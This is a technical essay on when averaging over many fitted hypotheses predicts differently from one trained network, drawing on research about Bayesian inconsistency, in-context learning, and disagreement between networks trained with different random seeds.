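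With 100,000 training examples, about 70,000 are hard. Each bad classifier has a 2^(−70,000) chance of labelling all the hard examples correctly, but the list of bad classifiers is infinite, so one of roughly the first 2^(70,000) will probably do so. Because the prior falls slowly along the list, specifying this lucky classifier takes about 70,000 bits. The good classifier takes few bits to specify, but describing which labels it gets wrong takes about 72,200 more. MDL therefore selects the lucky classifier, which is wrong on 35% of new inputs. More data do not help, because both code lengths grow in proportion to the data and another lucky classifier appears further down the list.

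The MAP estimate fails in the same way. The full Bayesian average does too if the bad classifiers are slightly worse than chance on hard inputs. Nearly all the posterior then goes to these classifiers, and voting can't remove their errors.

But there is a way of selecting a single classifier that works. Grünwald and Langford prove that the error approaches the best achievable if one chooses the classifier c that minimises

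training error + √((ln(1/P(c)) + ln m) / (2m))

where m is the number of examples. If the good classifier has a prior of 1/2, its score with 100,000 examples is about 0.208. The lucky one makes no training errors but scores 0.493, because its prior is so small. The bound behind this formula needs independent examples from a fixed source, but doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. This is a real advantage over the Bayesian average, and it comes from choosing a classifier by a guarantee about errors.

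Grünwald and Langford also show that, over many predictions, the Bayesian average's error rate can't exceed the entropy, in bits, of the best classifier's error rate. If the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time, the limit is about 8%. Their construction also requires an unusually rich class of classifiers and a prior that falls slowly. With a finite list of classifiers, the posterior would concentrate on the best one. Grünwald and Langford did not extend the proof to classifiers with graded outputs, such as neural networks, though they suspect that similar cases exist.

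Widening the class of hypotheses is less certain to help here. The posterior could converge again if the class also contained every mixture of its hypotheses, but Grünwald and Langford warn that the mixture with the lowest log loss may mislabel more inputs than the good classifier does.

### Giving the data less weight

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a similar problem in ordinary regression. In their main experiment, the outcome depended on four of 50 or 100 possible predictors. At about half the data points, the predictors and the outcome were all exactly zero. The other points had noise, but the model assumed equal noise everywhere. Standard Bayesian averaging put too much weight on models with too many predictors and predicted badly, even though the all-zero points lie on the correct line.

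The models make nearly the same prediction when all the predictors are zero and disagree elsewhere. Their average is therefore sharp at zero and spread out elsewhere, so it fits the uneven noise better than any one model can. The average can have a lower log loss than the best single model but a higher squared error. It recovered only with a very large amount of data, and needed more with 100 predictors than with 50.

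The repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ P(D | h)^η × P(h)

Raising the likelihood to the power 1 gives Bayes' rule, and raising it to the power 0 ignores the data. Grünwald's SafeBayes method tries a range of powers. For each one, it goes through the data in order, adds up the expected log loss on the next point of a model drawn from the posterior, and then picks the power with the lowest total. When the hypotheses disagree, a single drawn model has a much higher expected log loss than the averaged prediction, so this rule penalises a posterior that does well only by mixing conflicting models.

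In a simpler version of the problem with 100 data points, SafeBayes set the power to about 0.4. SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was correct and far better when the model was wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen add that standard Bayes is fine for anyone who cares only about log loss.

This experiment doesn't favour selecting one model. Basing all predictions on the most probable number of predictors made every method slightly worse, and cross-validation, which chooses a model by its predictions on data left out of the fit, also had serious problems. Lowering the power wouldn't stop the average over the three shape rules from collapsing onto one rule either. With η = 0.4, a rule that makes ten fewer errors than each rival is still 81 times as probable as each of them, down from 59,049 times.

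### Pixels that are always black

Bayesian averaging can also do worse than a single model when the inputs change after training, even if the model class contains a good hypothesis. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive sampler, to approximate the posterior closely. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the Bayesian average for a 20-layer network was over five percentage points more accurate than a MAP estimate. On heavily pixelated versions, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the MAP estimate. In another test, a small network was trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographed house numbers, and the Bayesian average was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than the MAP estimate.

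The corner pixels of the handwritten digits are always black, which the network receives as zero. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the weight on a corner pixel never affects the training predictions or the likelihood. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior. A MAP estimate sets the weight to zero, the peak of the prior, while a posterior draw gives it a random value.

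If 100 such pixels light up with a brightness of 1, and each weight has a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 0.1, the pixels together add a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 to the input of each first-layer unit. These amounts average zero over the posterior, but the ReLU units cut off negative inputs. A unit that would otherwise receive an input of zero therefore has an average output of 0.40, while under the MAP estimate its output stays at zero. Averaging over more draws doesn't remove the difference.

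The same thing can happen without black pixels. If two pixels are always equally bright in training, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior spread. That spread affects predictions when a new image makes the pixels unequal. Izmailov and colleagues prove the same result for any fixed linear relation among the training inputs. This explains why random noise, which breaks such relations, hurt the Bayesian average badly, while rotating or shifting the digits hurt it much less. Raising the likelihood to a power above 1, which gives a "cold posterior", helped little overall.

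However, ensembles of ten separately trained MAP networks were also usually more robust than the Bayesian average. Each network had small weights on the black pixels, so their average did too. The experiments count against one kind of averaging, in which the weights that the data leave undetermined vary as widely as the prior allows.

A real fitted network also has less protection than the MAP estimate suggests. Its weights start at random values, and if a pixel is always black, only weight decay changes the weights attached to it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, such a weight takes about 13,900 steps to halve.

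The Bayesian reply is to change the prior. Izmailov and colleagues propose one called EmpCov, which gives the first-layer weights the covariance

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the scale and ε is a small positive number. Along directions in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε. With ε = 0.0001, the 100 lit pixels in the example would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. This prior uses the training images but not their labels. It made the Bayesian average much more robust for a fully connected network on digits and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10, and often competitive with ensembles. It did not remove the problem, and the average still lost to the MAP estimate on images with altered contrast.

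Whether zero is the right weight depends on what the input represents. Zero is a sensible guess for a black pixel at the edge of a digit. If the input is a warning light that never came on during training, a zero weight means that the MAP prediction does not change when the light comes on, while the Bayesian average may at least become less certain. The training data cannot be used to determine which response is better.

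### Weighting models by how well they predict

Stacking combines models without assuming that one of them is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, recommend it because they consider Bayesian model averaging flawed when the true source is not among the candidates. They leave out one observation at a time and record the probability that each model, fitted to the rest, gives to it. With log loss as the measure, stacking then chooses weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none negative and adding up to 1, to maximise

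Σᵢ ln Σₖ wₖ Pₖ(yᵢ | all data except i)

Unlike Bayes' rule, which scores each hypothesis separately, stacking scores the combination. Each of the three shape rules, with a 25% error rate, has a log loss of 0.56, but their equal mixture has a log loss of 0.48. With plenty of data, stacking therefore gives the rules nearly equal weights and labels every shape correctly.

Stacking's weights don't have to represent anyone's belief that a model is true, so stacking avoids much of Gelman and Shalizi's objection, and Gelman is among those who recommend it. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) describes combining models as more stable and flexible than selecting one. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) reports work suggesting that stacking can be more robust than Bayesian averaging, and that using weights that don't sum to 1 may improve predictions when none of the candidate models is true.

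A weighted sum of models still cannot reproduce every possible truth, as Yoo (2018) points out in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*. If all the models label a blue triangle 0, no set of weights will produce a 1. Stacking also scores models only on observations like those already collected. If the border pixels are black in every digit used for scoring, the scores give no reason to prefer the network that would ignore those pixels when they light up.

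## The view that one network can average internally

A language model can learn a task from its context, the text it has read so far, without any change to its weights. If someone types four English words with their French translations and then a fifth English word, the model usually supplies the French. Researchers call this in-context learning, and many explain it as Bayesian inference. On this view, the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, encode probabilities for several hypotheses about the process that produced the context, and the output is the weighted average of their predictions. A single setting of the weights could then represent many hypotheses about the world.

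### Why log loss rewards averaging

Suppose the training data consist of many sequences, each from its own process. Nature first draws a process h with probability P(h), and h then generates the sequence. The network reads the start of a sequence, c, and outputs a probability q(y) for each possible next symbol y. Among all the sequences that start with c, the next symbol is y with frequency

P(y | c) = Σₕ P(y | c, h) × P(h | c)

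because P(h | c) is the share of those sequences that came from h. The network's average log loss on them is −Σ P(y | c) ln q(y), summed over y, and this is lowest when q(y) equals P(y | c). But P(y | c) is the posterior predictive average, with the context in the place of the data. So the network with the lowest loss outputs the Bayesian average, even though nobody programmed it with Bayes' rule. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, also show that any loss above the minimum equals the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between the exact average and the network's output.

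Suppose a network is trained to predict coin tosses, and each sequence comes from a new coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Out of 60,000 sequences, about 3,000 begin with heads, heads, heads, tails, and about 2,000 of those continue with heads. The best output after these four tosses is therefore 4/6, which is Laplace's rule again. This is the average of the possible biases, weighted by their probability given the tosses, while the single most likely bias is 3/4. The network's average loss on the next toss in these sequences would be 0.654 if it output 3/4 and 0.637 if it output 4/6, so training pushes it towards the average.

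The network can average exactly over infinitely many coins without representing each bias separately. It can do this by counting the heads and the tosses and applying Laplace's rule.

The argument assumes that the network can express the average, that training finds the minimum, and that training sequences are unlimited. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, note that with a finite set of sequences, the loss is lowest for a network that reproduces the frequencies in that set. If only one training sequence starts with a particular run of twenty tosses, that network gives a probability of 1 to the toss that came next in that sequence.

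### Tests against an exact posterior

Müller and colleagues drew random curves from a Gaussian process, marked some points on each curve, and trained a transformer to predict the curve's height at a new place from those points. The exact posterior for this problem has a formula, so the network's predictions can be compared with it. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and its loss stayed close to the minimum for datasets of up to 2,000 points. The match improved as the network trained on more curves.

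In a harder version, the smoothness and scale of the curves were also unknown, so the exact average had no formula. The network still got closer to it, as measured by log loss, than a standard method that fits the single best smoothness and scale. The network was also more than 200 times faster than that method and at least 1,000 times faster than a sampler. This speed requires a long training run beforehand, but that run is done once for all the datasets the network is later given.

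Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, prove for Gaussian processes that some setting of a transformer's weights carries out gradient descent in its activations toward the mean and variance of the Bayesian average. They do not prove that training finds those weights. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a trained transformer with an exact Bayesian estimator in cases where the estimator is easy to compute, and finds the two remarkably close. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the transformers in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) often matched accurate but computationally intensive samplers, on both real and synthetic data, when estimating the whole posterior over hidden quantities.

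A network could match the average loss of Bayesian inference by using a heuristic that resembles it on typical contexts. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) makes this objection to earlier work and points out that nobody knows the true posterior for natural language. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) proposes a stricter test that compares the network with the exact average after each symbol and after deliberate changes to the source. A heuristic that gives the right average on every context predicts as well as the exact calculation, but a heuristic may fail on contexts unlike those in training.

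### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train a network to approximate the Solomonoff mixture. They first used easier data, in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of the bits just before it. An algorithm called Context Tree Weighting computes the exact Bayesian average over such sources. On sequences of 256 bits, the same length as in training, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM both matched it. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory.

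They then generated random programs in a tiny language with seven main instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks on the outputs. Without the step limit, the outputs would follow the Solomonoff mixture, so the ideal predictor for these data is a time-limited version of that mixture.

Nobody could compute that ideal predictor, so they compared the networks with an upper limit on its loss. They calculated the limit for each output from the prior probability of a shortened version of the program that produced it. All the networks beat this limit. The ideal predictor's loss would also be at or below the limit, because its sum includes that program, so we can't tell from this result how close the networks came to the ideal. Transformers trained on the programs also did slightly better on a separate set of algorithmic tasks.

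Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the mixture's universality. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports Sterkenburg's more pessimistic conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of the mixture's optimality properties.

### The posterior in the activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for the posterior inside the network. Their training data came from hidden Markov models, which output a symbol each time they move between hidden states. Even a predictor with a perfect model of the process has to infer the current state from the symbols, and its posterior over the states is called the belief state.

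In one of their examples, a process prints a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, over and over. A reader who starts at an unknown point in this cycle and sees 0 then 1 can tell that the random bit comes next. If the reader sees 1 then 0 instead, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The probability of a 1 is 0.5 in both cases, but in the first it reflects chance, and in the second it reflects the reader's uncertainty about the position in the cycle. A network that kept only its prediction of the next symbol would lose this distinction, which it needs to predict the symbols after that.

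In the main experiment, the process had three states. The transformer's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, had 64 entries. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from these numbers to the three probabilities in the exact belief state. Plotted in a triangle, the exact belief states form a fractal, and the map recovered its shape, even when they fitted it on only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map no longer recovered the fractal.

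A second process had 36 belief states, many of which led to the same next-symbol prediction. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit). For the distances between next-symbol predictions, R² was only 0.31. The network therefore represented belief states differently even when they led to the same next-symbol prediction.

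A linear map shows that the posterior can be read from the activations. Showing that the network uses the posterior requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. The processes are also very small, and all the sequences in an experiment came from the same process, so the network averaged over states and did not need to average over rules.

### A different prior from the one in the data

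In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a case in which the network's average differs from the one that minimises its training loss. Each task was a list of eight coefficients. The context contained up to 16 examples, and the output in each was the sum of eight inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus noise. Training used a fixed collection of tasks drawn from a Gaussian distribution over all possible tasks.

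The Bayesian average over only the tasks in the collection gives the lowest possible training loss. Averaging instead over all possible tasks, with the Gaussian prior, amounts to ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the first average, doing well on those tasks and badly on new ones. The behaviour changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above that threshold, more training on the same tasks moved the transformer closer to ridge regression. It solved new tasks nearly as well as ridge regression does, even though this left its training loss above the minimum.

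The same choice arises with coins. Suppose half the training coins land heads with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.8. After three heads in four tosses, the coin is 16 times as likely to be a 0.8 coin as a 0.2 coin, so the weighted average probability of heads is 0.76. A network that outputs 0.67 is wrong for this mix of coins. That output is exactly right for a uniform prior, though, and it will be more accurate on a fair coin.

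So "non-Bayesian" in the title means non-Bayesian relative to the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues checked whether the network had blurred the tasks together because it couldn't store so many, but it outperformed even the best blurred version of the first average on new tasks. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold. The network averages over tasks both below and above the threshold, and training determines which prior it uses. Either a preference for simple functions or the path of the search could explain the switch to the broader prior, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

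### Language models and coin tosses

Nobody can write down the prior of a general language model. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, therefore tested the martingale property, which holds for any prior as long as the order of the data carries no information. Under this property, the prediction for the next toss must equal the prediction for a later toss, averaged over everything that might come in between.

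Under Laplace's rule, the current prediction equals the average of the possible next predictions, weighted by their probabilities. After three heads in four tosses, the probability of heads is 2/3. If the fifth toss is heads, the probability for the sixth rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, it falls to 4/7. The weighted average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3. A predictor that always gave heads a probability of 0.75 would also pass this test, so passing doesn't prove that a predictor is averaging over hypotheses.

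Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 coin tosses and repeatedly had them generate 25 or 100 more. With 25, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 did not for two of the three coin biases tested. Deviations were more frequent with 100. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. In a separate test with a fair coin, Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's uncertainty about the bias shrank too slowly as the number of tosses grew. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

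Falck and colleagues acknowledge that small errors accumulate in such a test. A model with a 1% chance of departing from the pattern at each toss will do so at least once in 22% of runs of 25 tosses and 63% of runs of 100. The researchers therefore based most of their checks on short runs.

A broader reply is that a Bayesian who suspects that order matters should fail the test. The Solomonoff mixture includes hypotheses such as "1s until step 683, then 0s", so it doesn't have the martingale property either. Language models learn from text, where order nearly always matters. The results count against the claim that these models treat the order of the tosses as irrelevant, but they don't settle whether the models average over a wider set of processes. Someone who knows that the order is irrelevant would still get incoherent predictions from the models.

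GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been trained further to follow instructions (instruction tuning), and the argument from log loss need not apply to that training. The largest GPT-3 model, which had not been instruction-tuned, did better than both on the coins. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

### Rare processes

The exact average has a guarantee that its total squared error grows only with the logarithm of 1/w_μ, where w_μ is the prior weight of the true process. Real training, however, stops somewhat above the lowest possible loss. Li and Teng (2026) show in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that if a network's expected log loss over a whole sequence is η bits above the minimum, its total squared error can be larger by an amount of order η/w_μ.

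They prove that such cases exist by changing the exact average in one place. Suppose a context occurs in one training sequence in a million, and the symbols after it follow a fixed rule. The network outputs 0.5 for each of the next 10,000 symbols and is exact everywhere else. Each of these outputs adds at most one bit of loss, so the expected loss per sequence rises by at most 10,000/1,000,000, or 0.01 bits. But in a process that always produces this context, the changed outputs alone contribute a squared error of 5,000.

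The extra error, averaged over processes drawn from the prior, is only of order η because the processes that can have the largest extra error are also the rarest. A network can therefore have an almost perfect average score and still fail completely on a process that rarely appeared in training. Li and Teng suggest adding training data for rare but important tasks.

### The mixture as one of its own hypotheses

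Algorithmic information theory contains an exact version of the idea that one hypothesis can hold the average of all the others. The Solomonoff mixture ξ is a member of its own class, so it has a prior weight of 2^(−K(ξ)). Let ρ(x) be the largest value of w_ν ν(x), weight times likelihood, that any single hypothesis reaches on the data x. Since ξ is one of the candidates, and since ξ(x) is a sum in which ρ(x) is one term,

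2^(−K(ξ)) × ξ(x) ≤ ρ(x) ≤ ξ(x)

Poland and Hutter use this to show that the best single hypothesis matches the mixture up to a constant factor. If K(ξ) were 500 bits, MDL's description of the data would be at most 500 bits longer than the mixture's, however long the data. This requires hypotheses that can assign probabilities. Poland and Hutter explain that a 1983 result by Gács implies that no constant is large enough if each hypothesis has to be a program that prints the data.

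The constant factor doesn't make the next-symbol predictions equal, because a prediction depends on the ratio between two such values. Suppose ξ is 0.004 both for x followed by a 0 and for x followed by a 1. The mixture then gives each symbol a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that ρ is 0.004 for the first continuation and 0.001 for the second. Both values are within a factor of four of the mixture's, but dynamic MDL gives the 0 a probability of 0.8.

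Static MDL can differ even more, because the hypothesis it selects doesn't have to be ξ. After a long run of 0s, a 10-bit program for "0s forever" scores 2^(−10), while ξ can score at most 2^(−500). Static MDL therefore rules out a 1, while the mixture still gives it some probability, as in the earlier example of a fair coin and a coin that always lands on 0.

A large collection of sequences can change which hypothesis is best. If one coin lands heads 750 times in 1,000, "the bias is 0.75" is short and accurate. If a million sequences come from a million different coins, no single bias fits, and a list with one bias per coin would be very long. Laplace's rule is short and predicts all the sequences well. An MDL learner given the whole collection would therefore select a hypothesis that averages within each sequence.

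### Two levels of uncertainty

The coloured shapes show what a network can and can't average over. Suppose a network trains on many sequences of labelled shapes, where each sequence follows one of the four rules and each rule appears with a frequency equal to its prior probability. Three of the rules fit a context of red squares labelled 1 and blue circles labelled 0. Given that context, the output with the lowest loss assigns a blue square the label 1 with probability 0.40, the same as the Bayesian average.

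Suppose instead that the network trains on one set of red squares and blue circles, as an ordinary image classifier does. The loss is the same for all three rules and does not favor averaging them, so the network's answer for a blue square depends on the details of the training run.

In the first case, the uncertainty is about which process produced the context. The network can use its activations to average over the processes, because its training data contained many of them and its loss depended on weighing them correctly. In the second case, the uncertainty is about which weights the training data support. Training has already picked one setting of the weights, which the network applies to every context. Shai and colleagues make a similar distinction between learning the structure of a process and inferring its current state. *Learning Source Structure* cites work from 2024 that divides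 a predictor's error into the error from learning the distribution of tasks across sequences and the error from learning the current task within a sequence.

A network that averages perfectly over processes still has the second kind of uncertainty. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM both matched the exact average on sequences of 256 bits. At 1,024 bits, the transformers failed, but the LSTMs still predicted well. The training data gave no basis for choosing between the two networks, and neither network's internal average included the other's predictions. *Universal priors* reports a milder change. On sequences longer than those in training, the transformer's outputs resembled those of a Bayesian who raises the likelihood to a power, as SafeBayes does.

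Engineers can move some of the second kind of uncertainty into the first by training on more varied data. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* describes the ideal version, a learner with a prior over priors. Engineers can also distil an ensemble by training one network to reproduce the ensemble's averaged predictions. Both methods still produce a single setting of the weights, which has to respond to inputs that even the new training data don't cover. For example, if none of the sequences of shapes included a triangle, two networks could agree on every square and circle, average correctly over all four rules, and still label the first blue triangle differently.

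## How much equally good fits disagree on new inputs

Discarding the other hypotheses changes a prediction only if they predict something different. Two networks with very different weights are interchangeable for triangles if they label every triangle the same way. The effect of keeping only one fitted network therefore depends on how often equally good fits disagree, and on which inputs.

### Counting the functions that fit

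The seven-bit functions that Mingard and colleagues studied have 128 possible inputs. If we know the correct outputs for 64 of them, 2⁶⁴ yes-or-no functions still fit, and half of these output yes on any given unseen input. If we weight the functions equally, their average prediction therefore stays at 0.5, as it did for the urn.

How many of these functions matter depends on the prior. Suppose one simple rule fits the data, and consider the functions that follow the rule on every input except one. Naming the exception takes seven more bits, so a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit gives each of these functions 1/128 of the rule's weight. Of these functions, 64 fit the data, one for each unseen input, and together they have half the rule's weight. But only one of them disagrees with the rule on any particular unseen input. If we ignore more complicated functions, the average gives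 the rule's answer a probability of 0.995.

The same number of functions fit in both cases. To find out which case is closer to real networks, researchers train the same network repeatedly and compare the results.

### A measure of disagreement

The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction p, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The disagreement among several networks on an input is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average of their separate entropies:

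disagreement = H(average p) − average H(p)

Suppose one network gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and the disagreement is the difference, 0.92 bits. If both networks give 0.5, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero, so the average alone doesn't show whether the networks disagree. Kirsch explains in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) that this disagreement is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of network. It measures how much we would expect to learn about the output by finding out which network to use.

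For the blue square, the three rules have posteriors of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and each gives its answer with probability 1. Weighted by the posteriors, their disagreement is 0.97 bits. On a blue triangle, all three rules output 0, so the disagreement is zero, even if the true label is 1. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) stress in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that disagreement can't reveal an error that all the networks share.

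### Networks with the same test score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The paper distinguishes this from a flaw in the data, such as the ink that doctors often draw on the skin around lesions they think are cancerous. Relying on the ink helps a network on the training data, so every well-trained network should learn to do it. When a procedure is underspecified, networks from identical training runs can have different faults.

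D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 1.2 and D = 1. But under the standard epidemic equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 1.5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, they found that the starting value of D largely determined the forecast.

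They then looked for the same effect in large networks. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, fifty times on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On the ordinary test photographs, the networks' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the altered ones.

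Even on ordinary photographs, two of these networks gave different labels 16% of the time. They disagreed on 51% of the photographs in ObjectNet, which shows objects in more varied settings, and on 25% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. Two runs of a larger classifier with more pretraining disagreed less often, on 25% of ObjectNet photographs and 9% of the matching ImageNet photographs. Some of this difference may be because the larger classifier's thirty runs all started from the same pretrained weights and varied only in the final stage of training.

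McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a larger gap in a language model. They fine-tuned (further trained) one pretrained model, BERT, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. On held-out examples from the same source, all the networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of networks gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

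The researchers also tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs for which simple shortcuts give the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks whether the words match will classify this as an implication. On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so the best and worst networks gave different answers to about two thirds of them. Even the best network did not reliably make the distinction, since guessing would score 50%. The variation was concentrated in one of the six main categories of HANS, and the networks' results were fairly consistent on the other five.

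The 100 networks learned at least two strategies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the networks that relied on word overlap and those that did better lay in separate basins of the loss surface. A sampler that stays in one basin would therefore probably miss one of the strategies.

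Differences in accuracy can also come from the test set. Two networks with the same true accuracy make different mistakes, and a small test set will happen to contain more of one network's mistakes than the other's. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimated this effect by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller model, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of the true error rate was only 0.21. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from differences in true accuracy.

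If this explanation is right, the networks differ less in quality than in score, but they still disagree, because networks that made the same mistakes would get the same score on any test set. It is also a poor explanation for the range from 0% to 66.2%. D'Amour and colleagues checked for this effect in their own results by comparing the spread in accuracy with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the networks. The spread was consistent with chance on ordinary photographs but clearly larger than chance would produce on ObjectNet.

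### Language models trained more than once

Training a large language model from scratch is expensive, so for years there were few sets of language models that differed only in random seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) examines fifty pretraining runs of small models and finds that their average performance on standard tasks is largely stable across seeds. But two models that each answer 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly could agree on anywhere from 20% to 100% of them. The study therefore also compares individual answers, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two models each answer "yes" half the time, they will agree on about 50% of questions by chance, so agreement on 75% gives a kappa of 0.5.

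Another way to compare two models is to measure how much their probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) differ. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracked this difference, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, through training. The models start by giving nearly equal probability to every token. Their predictions then converge sharply, diverge sharply, and slowly converge again. Larger models complete this last stage faster, and the smaller ones never complete it. The models agree more on frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than on rare tokens and content words.

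A few runs can account for much of the measured disagreement. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) finds that two of nine runs of a model with 410 million parameters (weights), each trained with a different random seed, were much further from the rest. Both had jumps in loss during training and performed unusually badly. They are poor examples of equally good fits, so a study that includes such runs will overstate how much good fits disagree.

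Seeds still matter in larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The results varied more between these runs than with any change the researchers tried in the data or training recipe. Yet all three models wrote their reasoning entirely in Greek and at similar length, between 132 and 152 words. The fine-tuning evidently determined some behaviours and let others vary with the seed. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, and the model sends each token through only some of its weights, which may make it more sensitive to the seed than other designs.

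Most of these studies measure averages over ordinary text or standard tasks. The BERT networks also agreed on 93% of ordinary examples, and the differences appeared only when McCoy and colleagues chose sentences that separated the two strategies. High average agreement between recent models is therefore weak evidence that they would agree on inputs chosen this way.

### Different circuits with the same predictions

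Different circuits can compute the same function, as with the two ways of recognising a red square. Similarly, we can compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, as "A or B, but not both" or as "A and not B, or B and not A". These circuits agree on every input, so knowing both gives no more predictions than knowing one.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR. They searched it exhaustively and found 85 circuits, parts of the network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. They also tested two candidate algorithms by changing the network's internal values and checking whether the output changed as it would if the network were running each algorithm. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 perfect ways to match them to the network's units.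 The standard criteria for explaining a network therefore didn't single out one explanation, even for a network this small.

Several circuits can explain the same behaviour, which is a problem for anyone who wants to understand the network, but this does not show that equally good fits disagree. The circuits all explain one fitted network, which gives one prediction for each input, so the number of circuits does not measure epistemic uncertainty about the next prediction.

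Circuits that agree on every input seen so far can still differ on others. For example, the formulas a + b − 2ab and |a − b| both compute XOR when a and b are each 0 or 1. When both inputs are 0.5, the first formula gives 0.5 and the second gives 0. Dropping one of the formulas matters only if inputs such as 0.5 occur.

One network can also contain circuits for two rules that predict differently. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A small network trained on some of the sums can first memorise them and much later start to answer new sums correctly, a change called grokking. A forum post, *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms*, cites the finding by Nanda and colleagues that the circuits for the general method begin to form almost at the start of training,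 while memorisation still determines the output. Both methods fit the training sums, and the network gradually shifts from memorisation to the general method.

The post concludes that we should not picture each basin of the loss surface as holding one algorithm. A commenter replies that every blend of the two methods is a different algorithm with its own basin, so the network passes through many basins. They disagree largely about what to call a basin. Either way, one setting of the weights can contain more than one circuit. But the network still gives one answer to each new sum, and before the shift that answer is usually wrong, even though the circuit for the right method has already begun to form.

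### Disagreement in larger models

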